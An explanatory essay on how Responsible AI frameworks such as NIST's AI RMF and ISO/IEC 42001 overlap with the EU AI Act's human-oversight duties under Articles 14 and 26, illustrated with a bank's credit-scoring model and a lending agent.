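# How Responsible AI Frameworks and Human-Oversight Requirements Overlap in Practice

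## Responsible AI, AI governance and human oversight: the basic terms

Responsible AI refers to efforts to build and use artificial intelligence safely, fairly and accountably. A Responsible AI framework turns that aim into principles, practices or controls, which are usually voluntary. A control is a specific measure against a risk, such as a required review or a log. AI governance covers the roles, policies, records and decisions by which an organisation directs and checks its own use of AI. Human oversight is the narrower, assigned work of monitoring an AI system and intervening when needed to reduce harm, and the person who does it is the overseer. The three overlap heavily, and an organisation that uses AI for decisions about people may need to do much the same work under each.

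For example, a bank that lends to consumers might buy an AI model from a software company. The model reads a loan application and returns a score, an estimate of how likely the applicant is to repay. A loan officer considers the score along with the rest of the file and decides whether to approve the loan. Under the EU AI Act, the European Union's law on artificial intelligence, the software company is the provider, the party that develops a system (or has it developed) and supplies it under its own name. The bank is the deployer, the party that uses the system in its work. The Act lists credit scoring among its high-risk uses, which carry heavier duties.

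Later the bank adds an AI agent, a system that chooses and carries out a series of actions, often with software tools, to reach a goal. The agent gathers the applicant's documents, applies the score, drafts the decision and sends it. The loan officer, who used to handle every application, may now handle none unless someone gives her a role in the new workflow.

### What people mean by "Responsible AI"

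Writers on Responsible AI often leave the term undefined. In *Unravelling Responsible AI* (2025), Reyes-Cruz, Perez Vallejos and colleagues conducted an umbrella review (a review of existing reviews) of how the term is used. They searched four databases for reviews published between 2013 and May 2024, screened 555 papers and kept 12. Five of the 12 gave no definition, though all of them assumed an understanding of what the term entails. Several used it as a synonym for, or a component of, ethical AI or trustworthy AI.

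"Responsible" had five meanings across the 12 papers. It could mean accountability when something goes wrong, an organisation's commitment to society, or a set of practices and principles for developers. It could also mean careful use of AI by ordinary users, including teaching them to use it carefully, or people's motives and incentives for following the principles.

The twelve papers are a small and rather odd sample. They include reviews on dentistry, auditing and chatbots for engineering students, and two never mention Responsible AI by name. The counts are therefore weak evidence of how companies use the term. But an earlier review that Reyes-Cruz and colleagues cite found a similar pattern, with only five of 254 papers specifically addressing the definition. If the bank announces that it practises Responsible AI, it might mean that a named executive answers for wrongful refusals or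 that the loan officers took a course, and both meanings fit the literature. Reyes-Cruz and colleagues suggest a plainer phrase, "AI made responsibly", partly because the usual one can mislead the public into thinking that the software itself is responsible.

"AI governance" is also a broad term, but its meanings are easier to order. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026), an analysis of governance documents from supranational bodies, finds that the term applies at several levels. Organisations do risk management and testing, sector bodies handle certification, standards and incident reporting, and at the level of society, governance involves protecting legal rights, such as workers' rights. A bank controls only the organisational level, so that is the relevant sense for comparing its internal programme with its external obligations. *Responsible AI* (2026), a paper on why principles often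 fail to reach practice, borrows a classification of these internal measures as structural, such as an ethics board or an AI officer; procedural, such as an audit or an impact assessment; or relational, such as staff training or talks with the people affected.

### Principles, frameworks, standards and laws

The documents that set out these expectations differ in force. Principles state what ought to be true of an AI system but not how to achieve it. *Responsible AI* reports more than 160 published sets of principles, from governments, industry bodies and universities. A voluntary framework adds steps to follow; the best-known American one is the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards institute. A certifiable standard has requirements precise enough for an outside auditor to confirm that an organisation meets them. One example is ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard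 for an AI management system (an organisation's connected policies, roles, audits and reviews for AI). A law binds everyone within its scope.

*The Governance Inversion Hypothesis* (2026), a paper on organisations' loss of control over their AI, groups the NIST framework, ISO/IEC 42001 and the AI Act as recent frameworks built on formal accountability, risk assessment and oversight. This is a fair description of their contents, but it would mislead as a guide to the bank's obligations. The bank must comply with the Act, whereas it may ignore the NIST framework and may choose whether to pay an auditor to certify it against the ISO standard.

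Nor is "voluntary" always as free as it sounds. The OECD's *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (2026) observes that business customers increasingly write AI risk management into their purchasing. The software company that sells the credit model may thus need a framework to win the bank's contract, though no regulator asks for one. (The OECD is an intergovernmental organisation of 38 member countries, and its guidance is itself voluntary.)

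Vocabulary also causes problems. According to the same guidance, NIST uses "mapping" risks for broadly the same work that the OECD's own due diligence standards call "identifying" them. It is worse when one word has two meanings. In the OECD's principles, deploying a system means making it available for use, which is more or less what the software company does in the example. In the AI Act, the deployer is the user, which in the example is the bank.

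### How oversight became a Responsible AI principle

Human oversight entered the European version of these principles on 8 April 2019, when an expert group appointed by the European Commission presented the *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019). A public consultation on the first draft had drawn more than 500 comments. The guidelines set seven requirements for trustworthy AI. The first is human agency and oversight, and the others are technical robustness, privacy, transparency, fairness, societal well-being and accountability. The guidelines came with an assessment list, which the group turned into a self-assessment checklist for developers and deployers after a pilot and published in July 2020.

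That first requirement combines autonomy and control. Recital 27 of the AI Act, part of the law's explanatory preamble, restates it by saying that AI should serve people, respect their dignity and autonomy, and work in a way that people can appropriately control and oversee. At the bank, autonomy mostly concerns the applicant, who has a life to plan and may want to contest a refusal, while control concerns the loan officer. A bank could give its officers a working stop button and still fail to treat applicants as individuals. The recital also describes the seven as non-binding ethical principles and says that they leave the Act's binding requirements untouched. One of those binding requirements, in Article 14, is human oversight of high-risk systems, so "human oversight" now names both an ethical principle and a legal duty.

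The OECD took longer to adopt the phrase "human agency and oversight". Its *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), adopted by its governments in May 2019, was the first intergovernmental standard on AI. OECD recommendations are not legally binding, but they express a political commitment by the governments that adhere to them. Until May 2024, the text called for safeguards such as "capacity for human determination", under a principle on human-centred values and fairness. *The 2024 update to the OECD AI Principles* (Giardini and Fritz, 2024) shows that the revision that month replaced those words with "human agency and oversight". The revision also expanded the safety principle, which now calls for mechanisms to override, repair or safely shut down a system that risks undue harm. The current text therefore treats oversight both as a protection for people's rights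 and as a way to stop a system in an emergency.

### What overseers do

Neither 2019 text describes in detail what an overseer does. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), written by a group of computer scientists, psychologists, lawyers and philosophers, offers a working definition. It defines oversight as a deliberate activity that somebody assigns, trains people for and gives a place in the organisation. Overseers monitor the system's operation and output, and intervene when professional judgment, set criteria or the law call for action. Under this definition, oversight is effective if it makes harms less likely and less severe. That test is demanding, because a complete record of a loan officer's approvals, for example, does not show that fewer people were wrongly refused loans.

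Gaube and colleagues also divide human oversight into at least three layers. In the real-time layer, a loan officer corrects one decision before it takes effect. In the systemic layer, a developer monitors results over weeks and retrains the model when its accuracy drifts. In the compliance layer, a compliance officer enforces legal and contractual obligations, for instance by ordering retraining.

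The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions, defines human oversight more narrowly. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) requires at least one human operator who monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene. The paper focuses on real-time oversight because that is the last chance to stop a bad output from taking effect. It also distinguishes "meaningful" oversight, in which the person can do substantive work rather than perform a formality, from "effective" oversight, which tangibly improves outcomes.

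On the wide definition of oversight, the compliance officer who orders a retraining is overseeing the system, but on the narrow one she is doing AI governance and only the loan officer is overseeing it. This difference in definition explains some of the disagreement about whether oversight and governance are one subject or two. Even the EDPS mixes them in practice. Its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) begins with a documented governance framework for oversight, including roles, responsibilities and escalation procedures.

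Most discussions of where the person stands use the terms that the 2019 EU guidelines name:

- **Human in the loop:** a person approves each output. The loan officer reads every letter the agent drafts before it goes out.
- **Human on the loop:** a person watches and can step in. The agent sends its letters itself while the officer follows a screen of decisions and can halt it.
- **Human in command:** a person decides whether and how the organisation uses the system at all. The bank's credit committee decides whether the agent may handle mortgages, say, or withdraws it.

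The arrangements can coexist, and a sensible bank would probably want the credit committee's decision in addition to one of the others. *Beyond Procedural Compliance* (2025), an essay on oversight and well-being, objects that they all fix points of human involvement in a technical process and so capture only part of oversight; the rest depends on whether people can recognise when restraint is needed. In practice, putting a person "in the loop" also does not guarantee that they can act. The law firm DLA Piper warns that a governance document may give a person this role while the real workflow gives them too little time.

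### Automation, autonomy and two kinds of "process"

Automation and autonomy are easy to confuse because both take work off people. In ordinary usage, an automated system follows fixed rules. A bank's computer that refuses every applicant under 18 is automated but uses no AI; the EDPS notes that automated decision-making can run on predefined rules alone. An autonomous system chooses how to act. Under the OECD's definition, AI systems infer from their input how to produce an output, and they vary in how autonomous they are.

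The bank's two systems are far apart on that scale. The scoring model goes beyond fixed rules, because nobody wrote its formula by hand, but it has very little autonomy. It takes an application, returns a number and stops. The agent has much more autonomy. If a payslip is missing, it might write to the applicant, search another database or carry on without the payslip, and nobody needs to have decided in advance which it will do. Checking the score before each decision was a reasonable way to oversee the model, but it does not cover what the agent does before the score appears, such as contacting the applicant or leaving out a document.

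"Process" also has two uses here. The first refers to the steps an organisation takes to govern its AI. *A Matrix for Selecting Responsible AI Frameworks* (Narayanan and Schoeberl, 2023), written for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, describes process frameworks as qualitative guidance that sets out systematic, actionable tasks. Such frameworks go beyond principles by specifying tasks such as documenting data, carrying out an impact assessment or setting up a channel for complaints. The paper sorts about 40 of them by the team that would use them (developers or governance staff) and by whether they focus on a system's components, its lifecycle or its characteristics.

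This scheme assigns both the NIST framework and the 2019 EU guidelines to governance staff, so the guidelines count as a process framework here, while the AI Act's recital treats them as a set of principles. Both descriptions fit because the document contains principles and an assessment list. Narayanan and Schoeberl's main criticism is that many frameworks don't specify who should use them, or name an audience as broad as "AI practitioners". A small team and a large bank can adopt the same general document, but each has to work out who does what.

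The OECD's 2026 guidance is a recent framework of this type. Under its six steps, an enterprise builds responsible conduct into its policies, identifies and assesses possible harms, prevents or reduces them, tracks the results, reports on them and helps repair the damage it has caused. The bank could use these steps to check whether its scores disadvantage some group of applicants and to arrange a remedy for people it wrongly refused. The steps do not by themselves determine whether the agent may send a refusal letter on its own.

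That question belongs to the other sense of "process", meaning the lending work itself. A process-centred approach decides how much an AI system may do alone at each step, rather than once for the whole system. The bank might let the agent collect documents freely from an approved list of sources, apply the score but never alter it, draft any letter, and send approvals of small loans, but hold every refusal for a loan officer. These obligations, permissions and prohibitions form a frame within which the agent may choose its own actions. Researchers call this framed autonomy.

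People who work on these requirements disagree about how the bank should fit them together. Some treat human oversight as one component of a governance programme, so that a single set of roles, reviews and logs serves every framework and law. Others hold that oversight is a separate legal duty, which the bank cannot meet by adopting a framework or earning a certificate. Advocates of process-centred autonomy start from the lending work and ask what the agent may do at each step before asking who oversees it. Which approach looks best depends on questions that are still disputed: whether overseers catch errors, how much work the requirements duplicate, which problems all of them miss, and whether limits on each step would catch those problems.

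## The case for treating human oversight as part of one governance programme

The case for putting human oversight inside an organisation-wide programme starts from a gap between the people who review decisions and the people who can change how the system is used. The bank's loan officer can override the score on an application, but she cannot give herself more time per file, order a test of the model, call in the software company's engineers or switch the model off for the whole bank. Those steps take money and authority, and the managers who have both may never look at a loan application. An override button is a feature of one system, but the bank as a whole is responsible for the officer's training, her workload, the route for her complaints and the manager who acts on them.

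Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025) make part of this argument in *AI and Human Oversight*. They hold that overseers need rigorous training, regular reviews and enough authority to challenge a system's output. They also warn of a "moral crumple zone", in which a person with little real control over a decision takes the blame when an opaque system fails. An officer who has 90 seconds per file and no one to report to is in roughly that position.

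NIST's *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026), which announces a draft guide to technology risk, recommends expressing AI, cybersecurity, privacy and supply-chain risks in common financial, mission and reputational terms. Executives can then divide resources among them. For example, a request for two more loan officers competes with a request for better network security, so someone senior has to see both.

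Banks have long managed their models in a similar way. The documents that US regulators withdrew in April 2026, when they issued new guidance on model risk, include a 1997 guide to examining credit scoring models and the 2011 guidance that had governed banks' practice since, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). RegAlert's *Interagency Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) summarises the replacement as emphasising clear accountability, independent challenge, oversight of vendors and documentation throughout a model's life. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) is aimed mostly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. A bank of that size probably already has one person who owns the scoring model and another who validates it, so it would make sense to send the loan officer's reports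 to them.

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises US national banks, comes close to endorsing this view. In a framework for its examiners, the OCC (2026) instructs them not to treat AI as a separate risk category and does not require banks to define a separate appetite for AI risk. Banks should instead manage AI's contribution to credit, compliance and operational risk through their existing risk framework. Human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop controls make up one of the OCC framework's 16 components, alongside others such as vendor risk and internal audit.

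Under the same framework, controls could tighten as the consequences of failure grow, whatever the sophistication of the technology. A simple rules-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps with internal drafts. The document mainly concerns generative and agentic systems, so it would apply to the lending agent. For an ordinary scoring model, a footnote points to the April guidance, which the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) introduces. (The framework's term for AI is "super intelligence", which federal agencies now use because of a presidential order of September 2026, as Dickey explains in *AI by any other name?*)

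### The four functions of the NIST framework

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, released in January 2023, offers a plan for such a programme that any industry can use. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) divides the work into four functions. Govern covers policies, roles, training and leadership, and applies across the other three. Map covers working out what a system is for, whom it could affect and where it is likely to fail, and then making a first decision on whether to go ahead. Measure covers testing before launch and during use. Manage covers ranking the risks, spending money on the important ones and responding when something goes wrong.

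The functions break down into 72 subcategories, each of which describes an outcome. Four of them matter most for oversight:

| Subcategory | Outcome | What the bank might do |
|---|---|---|
| GOVERN 3.2 | Policies define and differentiate people's roles in working with AI systems and in overseeing them | Write down who may depart from a score and who supervises the officers |
| MAP 3.4 | The organisation defines, assesses and documents how operators and practitioners become proficient with the system | Test whether officers can interpret a score before they use one |
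| MAP 3.5 | The organisation defines, assesses and documents its oversight processes, in line with its Govern policies | Describe how officers review applications and check that the procedure works |
| MANAGE 2.4 | Mechanisms exist, and people know their responsibilities, for overriding or deactivating a system that departs from its intended use | Name the manager who may suspend the model |

The wording of MAP 3.5 is the strongest textual support for treating human oversight as part of one governance programme. It requires oversight of a particular system to follow policies that the organisation has already set under Govern, so an engineering team cannot complete this item alone. Similarly, a working off switch does not satisfy MANAGE 2.4 if nobody knows whose job it is to use it.

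Still, oversight takes up little of the framework. Only three of the 72 subcategories mention it: GOVERN 3.2, MAP 3.5 and MAP 2.2, which covers documenting a system's knowledge limits and how people may use and oversee its output. None sets a minimum, such as a number of files per officer, or specifically requires testing whether overseers catch errors. MEASURE 1.2 does call for regular assessment of "existing controls". A conscientious bank could include its loan officers' reviews in that assessment, but a less conscientious one could leave them out. NIST also expects some organisations to choose only some of the subcategories.

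NIST is revising the framework but has not yet issued a new version. According to a notice on NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. In April 2026, NIST released a concept note for a profile that would adapt the framework to critical infrastructure, according to its *AI Risk Management Framework* page.

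The revision may affect GOVERN 3.2, which is currently in a category on workforce diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility. The subcategory's text mentions none of these, so the content could easily be kept under another heading. A bank that cites the subcategory by number in its policies should expect to update the reference.

### ISO/IEC 42001 and the place of oversight in it

ISO/IEC 42001 (*Information technology*, 2023) covers much of the same material in a form that an outside auditor can check. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC published it in December 2023, and CEN, the European standards committee, approved it without modification as a European standard in March 2026. That approval alone does not give it the legal effect of a harmonised standard under the AI Act. European standardisers have been preparing a separate document, EN 18286, for that purpose.

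The requirements are in clauses 4 to 10. Clause 4 concerns which AI the organisation uses, who has a stake in it and what the management system will cover. Clause 5 makes top management responsible for an AI policy and for assigning roles. Clause 6 deals with planning, including a risk assessment, a plan for treating the risks and an assessment of the AI's impact on people. Clause 7 covers resources, competence, awareness, communication and documents. Clause 8 requires the organisation to carry out its plans and repeat the assessments. Clause 9 requires monitoring, internal audits and a management review, and clause 10 requires the organisation to correct failures and keep improving.

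These clauses follow the plan-do-check-act cycle. According to The AI Journal's *Global AI Governance*, an organisation defines the scope, risks and objectives (plan), implements policies and controls (do), monitors and evaluates the results (check), takes corrective action (act), and then starts again. ISO's standards for quality and information security have the same clause structure, so a bank that holds a security certificate can extend its existing audits and reviews to AI.

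Annex A adds 38 controls under nine headings, such as internal organisation, impact assessment, data and suppliers. An organisation chooses which to adopt by comparing them with the risks it has found. It then writes a statement of applicability, which lists the controls it needs and justifies each inclusion or exclusion. The bank, which buys its model, might exclude a control on designing AI systems and keep all those on suppliers.

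Human oversight is harder to find in the standard. It does not appear in the headings of clauses 4 to 10 or in the titles of the 38 controls, but it does come up in Annex B, the guidance on implementing those controls. One control requires the organisation to define and allocate AI roles, and RiskProfs reports that human oversight is among the areas the standard lists for these roles. When NIST matched its framework to the final draft of the standard, it paired MAP 3.5 only with Annex B items, on design processes, technical documentation and information for users. It also linked GOVERN 3.2 and MAP 3.4 to clause 7.2, a binding requirement on competence.

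The contents page of the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024), an identical national edition of ISO/IEC 42001, labels Annex B "normative", a word that standards normally use for binding text. But the annex is titled "Implementation guidance for AI controls", its recommendations use "should" where the requirements use "shall", and an organisation may adapt them or use its own approach. ISO/IEC 42001 therefore requires the bank to allocate AI roles, make sure that people are competent and assess the effects on applicants, but only recommends that one of those people be a reviewer with the power to override the model.

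Guidance can still become binding indirectly. If the bank concludes in its risk assessment that an officer must review every refusal, that review becomes part of its risk treatment plan, and an auditor can check for it. If the bank concludes that no review is necessary and argues this competently, the auditor would struggle to fail it on that ground alone. The strength of oversight under the standard therefore depends heavily on how well the bank judges risk.

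To certify the bank, an outside body first examines its documents, then visits to check whether practice matches them. It returns every year and repeats the full audit every third year. *ISO 42001 Explained*, published by the certification body DQS, stresses that the certifier does not design or implement the management system. This independence gives the certificate value to customers.

### Choosing a form of oversight by level of risk

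Neither document specifies when a person should approve each output and when it is enough to watch. Kandikatla and Radeljić propose a method for choosing, which they adapt from engineering standards on risk and on computer models of medical devices. It has two inputs. Model influence is the weight of the system's output compared with other evidence. Decision consequence is the harm from a wrong decision, judged by its severity, its probability and the chance that someone detects the error in time. The two ratings together give a level of risk:

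| | Low consequence | Medium consequence | High consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **High influence** | Medium | Medium-high | High |
| **Medium influence** | Low-medium | Medium | Medium-high |
| **Low influence** | Low | Low-medium | Medium |

High risk requires a human in command, medium to medium-high risk requires a human in the loop, and lower risk requires a human on the loop. Two of Kandikatla and Radeljić's three examples are scheduling patients' appointments and predicting which students will struggle. Scheduling has medium influence and low consequence, so staff only need to monitor it. The student prediction system is rated medium-high risk, so teachers review its recommendations before acting.

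In their other example, bank lending, they rate both influence and consequence as high, which puts a human in command. But elsewhere in the paper they write that credit approval typically needs human-in-the-loop review. The inconsistency comes partly from how they define "human in command". In their definition, a loan officer or risk manager makes the final decision on each loan and can also pause the whole system, which combines two arrangements that the 2019 EU guidelines keep apart.

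The bank could also choose a rating that suits it. Because its officer considers the score along with the rest of the file, the bank could rate the model's influence as medium, which would lower the risk to medium-high and change the prescribed oversight from in command to in the loop. Whether that rating is accurate depends on what the officers do. If they follow the score in 99 applications out of 100, the model's influence is high regardless of the procedure manual, and the bank can check this by counting how often they follow it. The lending agent's influence would be hard to rate as anything but high, because the agent applies the score and sends the decision.

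The method is cheap and repeatable, and it requires a bank to write down its reasons. Kandikatla and Radeljić illustrate it with scenarios but do not test it in an organisation, so it is unknown whether two risk managers would give the same system the same rating, or whether the prescribed oversight would reduce harm.

### A company standard and the evidence on adoption

Microsoft's *Responsible AI Standard, v2*, a set of company rules published in June 2022, uses "oversight" at two levels. One goal requires extra internal review of systems that could seriously harm people. Another, on human oversight and control, requires product teams to identify the people who will oversee a system. The teams must design the system so that these overseers can understand its intended uses, interpret its behaviour, know when and how to override it, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept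 a machine's output when other evidence should raise doubt. The teams must then evaluate whether the overseers can do this.

This is more specific than anything in the NIST framework. It also shows the limit of what a developer can do, because the overseer often works for the customer. Microsoft can design a clear warning, but it doesn't control how many files a customer's loan officer must finish in a day.

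Surveys suggest that governance programmes are more common than thorough checking. In the *AI Governance Profession Report 2025*, by the privacy professionals' association IAPP and the software company Credo AI, 77% of the organisations surveyed were working on AI governance. "Working on" is a broad term, and people who answer a survey about AI governance are more likely than most to have some. In McKinsey's *The State of AI*, published in March 2025 from a survey the previous summer, 27% of respondents whose organisations used generative AI said employees reviewed all of its output before use, and a similar share said employees reviewed a fifth of it or less.

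The two figures give some reason to doubt that a governance programme reliably produces oversight of individual outputs. They come from different samples, so one cannot be subtracted from the other. A low rate of review is also not always a failing, since nobody needs to approve every draft of an internal memo. Both surveys predate most companies' use of agents, whose separate actions far outnumber the documents an employee could read.

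### The scoring model from inventory entry to management review

A full programme might start by entering the bank's scoring model in the inventory of AI systems (GOVERN 1.6), since the bank can't oversee a model it doesn't know it has. The entry gives the model's provider, version, purpose and owner, who could be the head of consumer lending.

The owner then documents whom the model affects and where it is weak. Suppose the software company's documentation shows that few applicants in its training data were self-employed. The owner records this as a knowledge limit and uses the impact assessment to examine how a wrong score would affect self-employed applicants. The owner then rates the risk, proposes that an officer decide every application, and takes the proposal to the credit committee, which decides whether to go ahead.

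The bank then has to staff the reviews. If a proper review takes 15 minutes and the bank receives 400 applications a day, the reviews need 100 hours of work daily, or about 14 officers. A bank that pays for six has in effect limited each review to six or seven minutes. This problem becomes visible when one programme holds both the oversight procedure and the budget, but the model's design does not reveal it. The officers also need training in what the score means and in the model's known weakness.

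Once the model is in use, the bank tracks repayment, compares approval rates between groups and records how often officers depart from the score. Suppose that after four months officers in several branches report low scores for self-employed applicants with healthy accounts. Each officer has seen only a few cases and could attribute them to chance, but the model's owner receives all the reports, sees the pattern and asks the software company to investigate.

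That handover between companies is a weak point. In May 2026, more than 400 people took part in a NIST workshop on managing AI incidents. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users as an area for future work. The bank would do well to name a contact and a response time in its contract before an incident occurs.

If the company confirms the fault, the manager named under MANAGE 2.4 suspends the score for self-employed applicants, and officers assess them by hand, which works only if the officers still know how to do it. An internal audit later checks whether the reports reached the owner promptly. At the management review, senior managers look at the reports, the audit and the repayment figures together, and decide whether to pay for retraining, hire more officers or drop the model. They should also correct the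 cause, perhaps by having the purchasing team check training data before the next contract.

Without the programme, each officer might have corrected a few of her own cases while the bank went on refusing other self-employed applicants. This is the strongest argument for treating oversight as part of one programme. Correction still depends on officers noticing that the scores are wrong, which a programme can make more likely but cannot guarantee.

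### Certificates and safe systems

A critic could accept this whole approach and still object that an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows a working management system, not a safe AI system. That is correct about what the standard covers. According to The AI Journal, it addresses the management structure "as opposed to the AI systems themselves". The standard's introduction makes a similarly modest claim, that an organisation that conforms can generate evidence of its "responsibility and accountability" regarding its role with AI.

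The standard defines effectiveness as the extent to which an organisation carries out its planned activities and achieves its planned results. If the bank plans to review 5% of refusals and does so, the review is effective by this definition, even if most of the wrongful refusals are in the other 95%. Gaube and colleagues' test is much harder to pass because it requires oversight to make harm less likely and less severe.

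Defenders of the programme view can reasonably reply that a safety test covers only one version of a model on one set of data. If the bank later uses the model for mortgages, or the economy changes, the earlier test won't reveal any new errors. A management system at least requires someone to check the model again. The standard also requires the organisation to evaluate the results of using AI as part of its performance, so a bank that ignores wrongful refusals is running its management system badly. To find out how much this helps applicants, researchers would need to compare error rates at similar banks with and without such a programme, rather than count certificates.

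The bank can make its certificate more informative. Each quarter it could draw a random sample of refusals, have an experienced officer reassess them without seeing the score, and report the share of wrong refusals to the management review. The standard does not require this check, but a customer or regulator would learn more about whether the oversight works from that figure than from the certificate.

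## The case for a separate legal duty: human oversight under the EU AI Act

The best reason for a law that attaches oversight to each dangerous system separately is that a bank can pass every audit of its management system while nobody is able to stop one of its AI systems. Suppose the bank runs 60 systems, and its programme gives 59 of them an owner, a trained reviewer and an off switch. The sixtieth is a lending agent, set up by a regional manager, that sends refusals on Friday nights, when everyone with the authority to halt it has gone home. Good oversight of the other 59 systems doesn't help the people this agent wrongly refuses, and an auditor who checks ten of the 60 at random has a five-in-six chance of missing it.

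Voluntary controls are also easy to drop. In a bad year the bank could let its ISO certificate lapse, work through fewer of NIST's subcategories, or redo its risk assessment so that officers no longer have to review refusals. It would save the reviewers' salaries, but much of the harm from the extra mistakes would fall on applicants, who have no say in how much risk the bank accepts.

A bank also can't use its own programme to redesign a product it buys. If the scoring model comes with no explanation of its scores and no way to suspend it for one group of applicants, training the loan officer won't add these features. The bank can ask for both in its contract, but a small bank has little leverage over a large supplier. The AI Act therefore puts obligations on both the supplier and the bank. *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026), from the German engineering association VDE, divides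 these into design and information duties for providers and operational duties for deployers.

The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives a similar rationale, that existing laws offer some protection but not enough. It is often impossible to find out why an AI system reached a decision, so it can be hard to tell whether the system treated someone unfairly. The Commission also runs a voluntary scheme, the AI Pact, which is meant to help companies prepare for the law, not as a replacement for it.

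### Which systems carry the duty

Article 14, the Act's provision on human oversight, covers only high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because its use is listed in Annex III, as credit scoring and hiring are, or because it is part of a product, such as a surgical robot, that is regulated under the laws listed in Annex I.

Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which appeared on 19 May, the bank's scoring model remains high-risk even if a loan officer has the final say. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026), an analysis on a legal blog, quotes the guidelines as saying that human involvement "has no effect on the classification of the system as high ...". Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines high risk AI systems*, a law firm's briefing, explains that a person's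 involvement does not change what the system is for or the area in which people use it. The Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so that oversight cannot also exempt a system from the category.

This differs from the programme view. Under Kandikatla and Radeljić's method, the bank could lower its risk rating by pointing out that the officer also reads the rest of the file, but its duties under the Act would be the same whether or not she does.

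The guidelines are not final. *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026) notes that the consultation ran until 23 June 2026 and that the draft covers only classification, with guidance on compliance to follow.

### Article 14, paragraph by paragraph

The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the current text of the article, which has five paragraphs. The first requires the provider to design the system, with suitable interface tools, so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. The bank cannot do this on the supplier's behalf. The paragraph's only word about the quality of the oversight is "effectively", which the article does not define.

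Under the second paragraph, oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, whether they arise from the intended use or from reasonably foreseeable misuse. For the credit model, the main right at stake is probably non-discrimination, and a foreseeable misuse might be pricing mortgages with a score that the supplier built for small consumer loans. The paragraph emphasises risks that persist after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on data and accuracy. Oversight therefore doesn't replace those requirements, and a supplier that trained its model on poor data can't put this right by advising the bank to check the scores carefully.

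Under the third paragraph, oversight must be in proportion to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The provider can build measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. A built-in measure might be a screen that blocks a refusal until the officer has opened the applicant's file. A measure for the bank might be a rule that a second officer rereads every refusal above €50,000. The provider has to identify both kinds of measure before it sells the system, when it may know little about how many officers the bank employs.

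The fourth paragraph contains the best-known part of the article, a list of five things that the system must enable its overseers to do:

| What overseers must be able to do | What the loan officer might need |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | A plain statement that the training data included few self-employed applicants |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Training on the problem, and reminders on the screen |
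| Interpret the output correctly | An explanation of what a score of 620 means and what lowered it |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | A way to decide without the score, and no penalty for using it |
| Intervene in the system or stop it safely | A halt command that does not lose half-finished applications |

The words "as appropriate and proportionate" qualify the whole list. The supplier could reasonably argue that a model which returns one number and then stops needs no elaborate stop button, but that argument would be much harder to make for the agent. The item on automation bias is also weaker than some assume, because an officer can know that she tends to trust the score and still trust it.

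The fifth paragraph is stricter and much narrower. It concerns remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance by comparing, say, their faces with a database. A face scan that only confirms that a customer is who she claims to be, as in a banking app, doesn't count. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent, trained and authorised people have separately confirmed it, which is the only numerical minimum in Article 14.

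EU or national law can waive the double check as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match could lead to an arrest or a deportation. A weaker safeguard in Article 26 still bars the police from making a decision that harms someone's legal position based solely on the output of a system that identifies people after the event, for example from recorded footage.

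### The bank's duties under Article 26

Article 14 mainly binds the supplier. The European Commission's *Article 26* page lists the bank's own duties, starting with following the supplier's instructions. The bank must also assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support".

It could fail on any one of the four. An officer with 20 years in lending may never have learned what the score measures. Another may understand the score well but need a manager's signature to depart from it. A third may have full authority on paper but only 90 seconds per file. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* warns that teams point to an organisational chart and assume this is enough. A chart would show that the officer reports to the head of consumer lending, but not whether she has time to read an application.

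The Act leaves the bank free to organise its own staff and resources for oversight. The bank can therefore run the required oversight through its general governance programme, with the same owner, training records and management review. ISO/IEC 42001 leaves open the option of having no overseer, but Article 26 of the Act requires the bank to assign someone to this particular system, whatever its own risk assessment concludes.

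The Act would also change how the bank handles a suspected fault. Suppose again that officers notice low scores for self-employed applicants with healthy accounts. A bank with a good voluntary programme might ask the supplier to investigate and suspend the model only once the supplier confirmed the problem. Article 26 sets a lower threshold. The bank must suspend the model if it has reason to consider that the model may present a risk, as the Act defines the term, even when staff use it as instructed. It must also inform the supplier and the market surveillance authority, the national regulator for the Act, without undue delay.

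The Act gives banks and other financial institutions one concession: they automatically meet the "monitoring obligation" if they comply with the internal governance rules in EU financial law. This is the closest the Act comes to treating oversight as part of a general programme. The scope of the concession is debatable because the duties to suspend and to notify are in the same subparagraph as the duty to monitor, but the narrower reading, that it covers monitoring alone, seems more natural. Either way, it does not cover the duty to assign competent overseers, which is in a different paragraph.

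The bank's remaining duties are more routine. It has to keep the system's logs with the records that financial law already requires, and make sure that any input data it controls are relevant and representative. It must also tell applicants that it uses a high-risk system in decisions about them. Applicants may have a separate right to human involvement under Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. The bank must immediately report any serious incident it identifies. Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, has drawn attention to the Commission's draft guidance and reporting template for such incidents.

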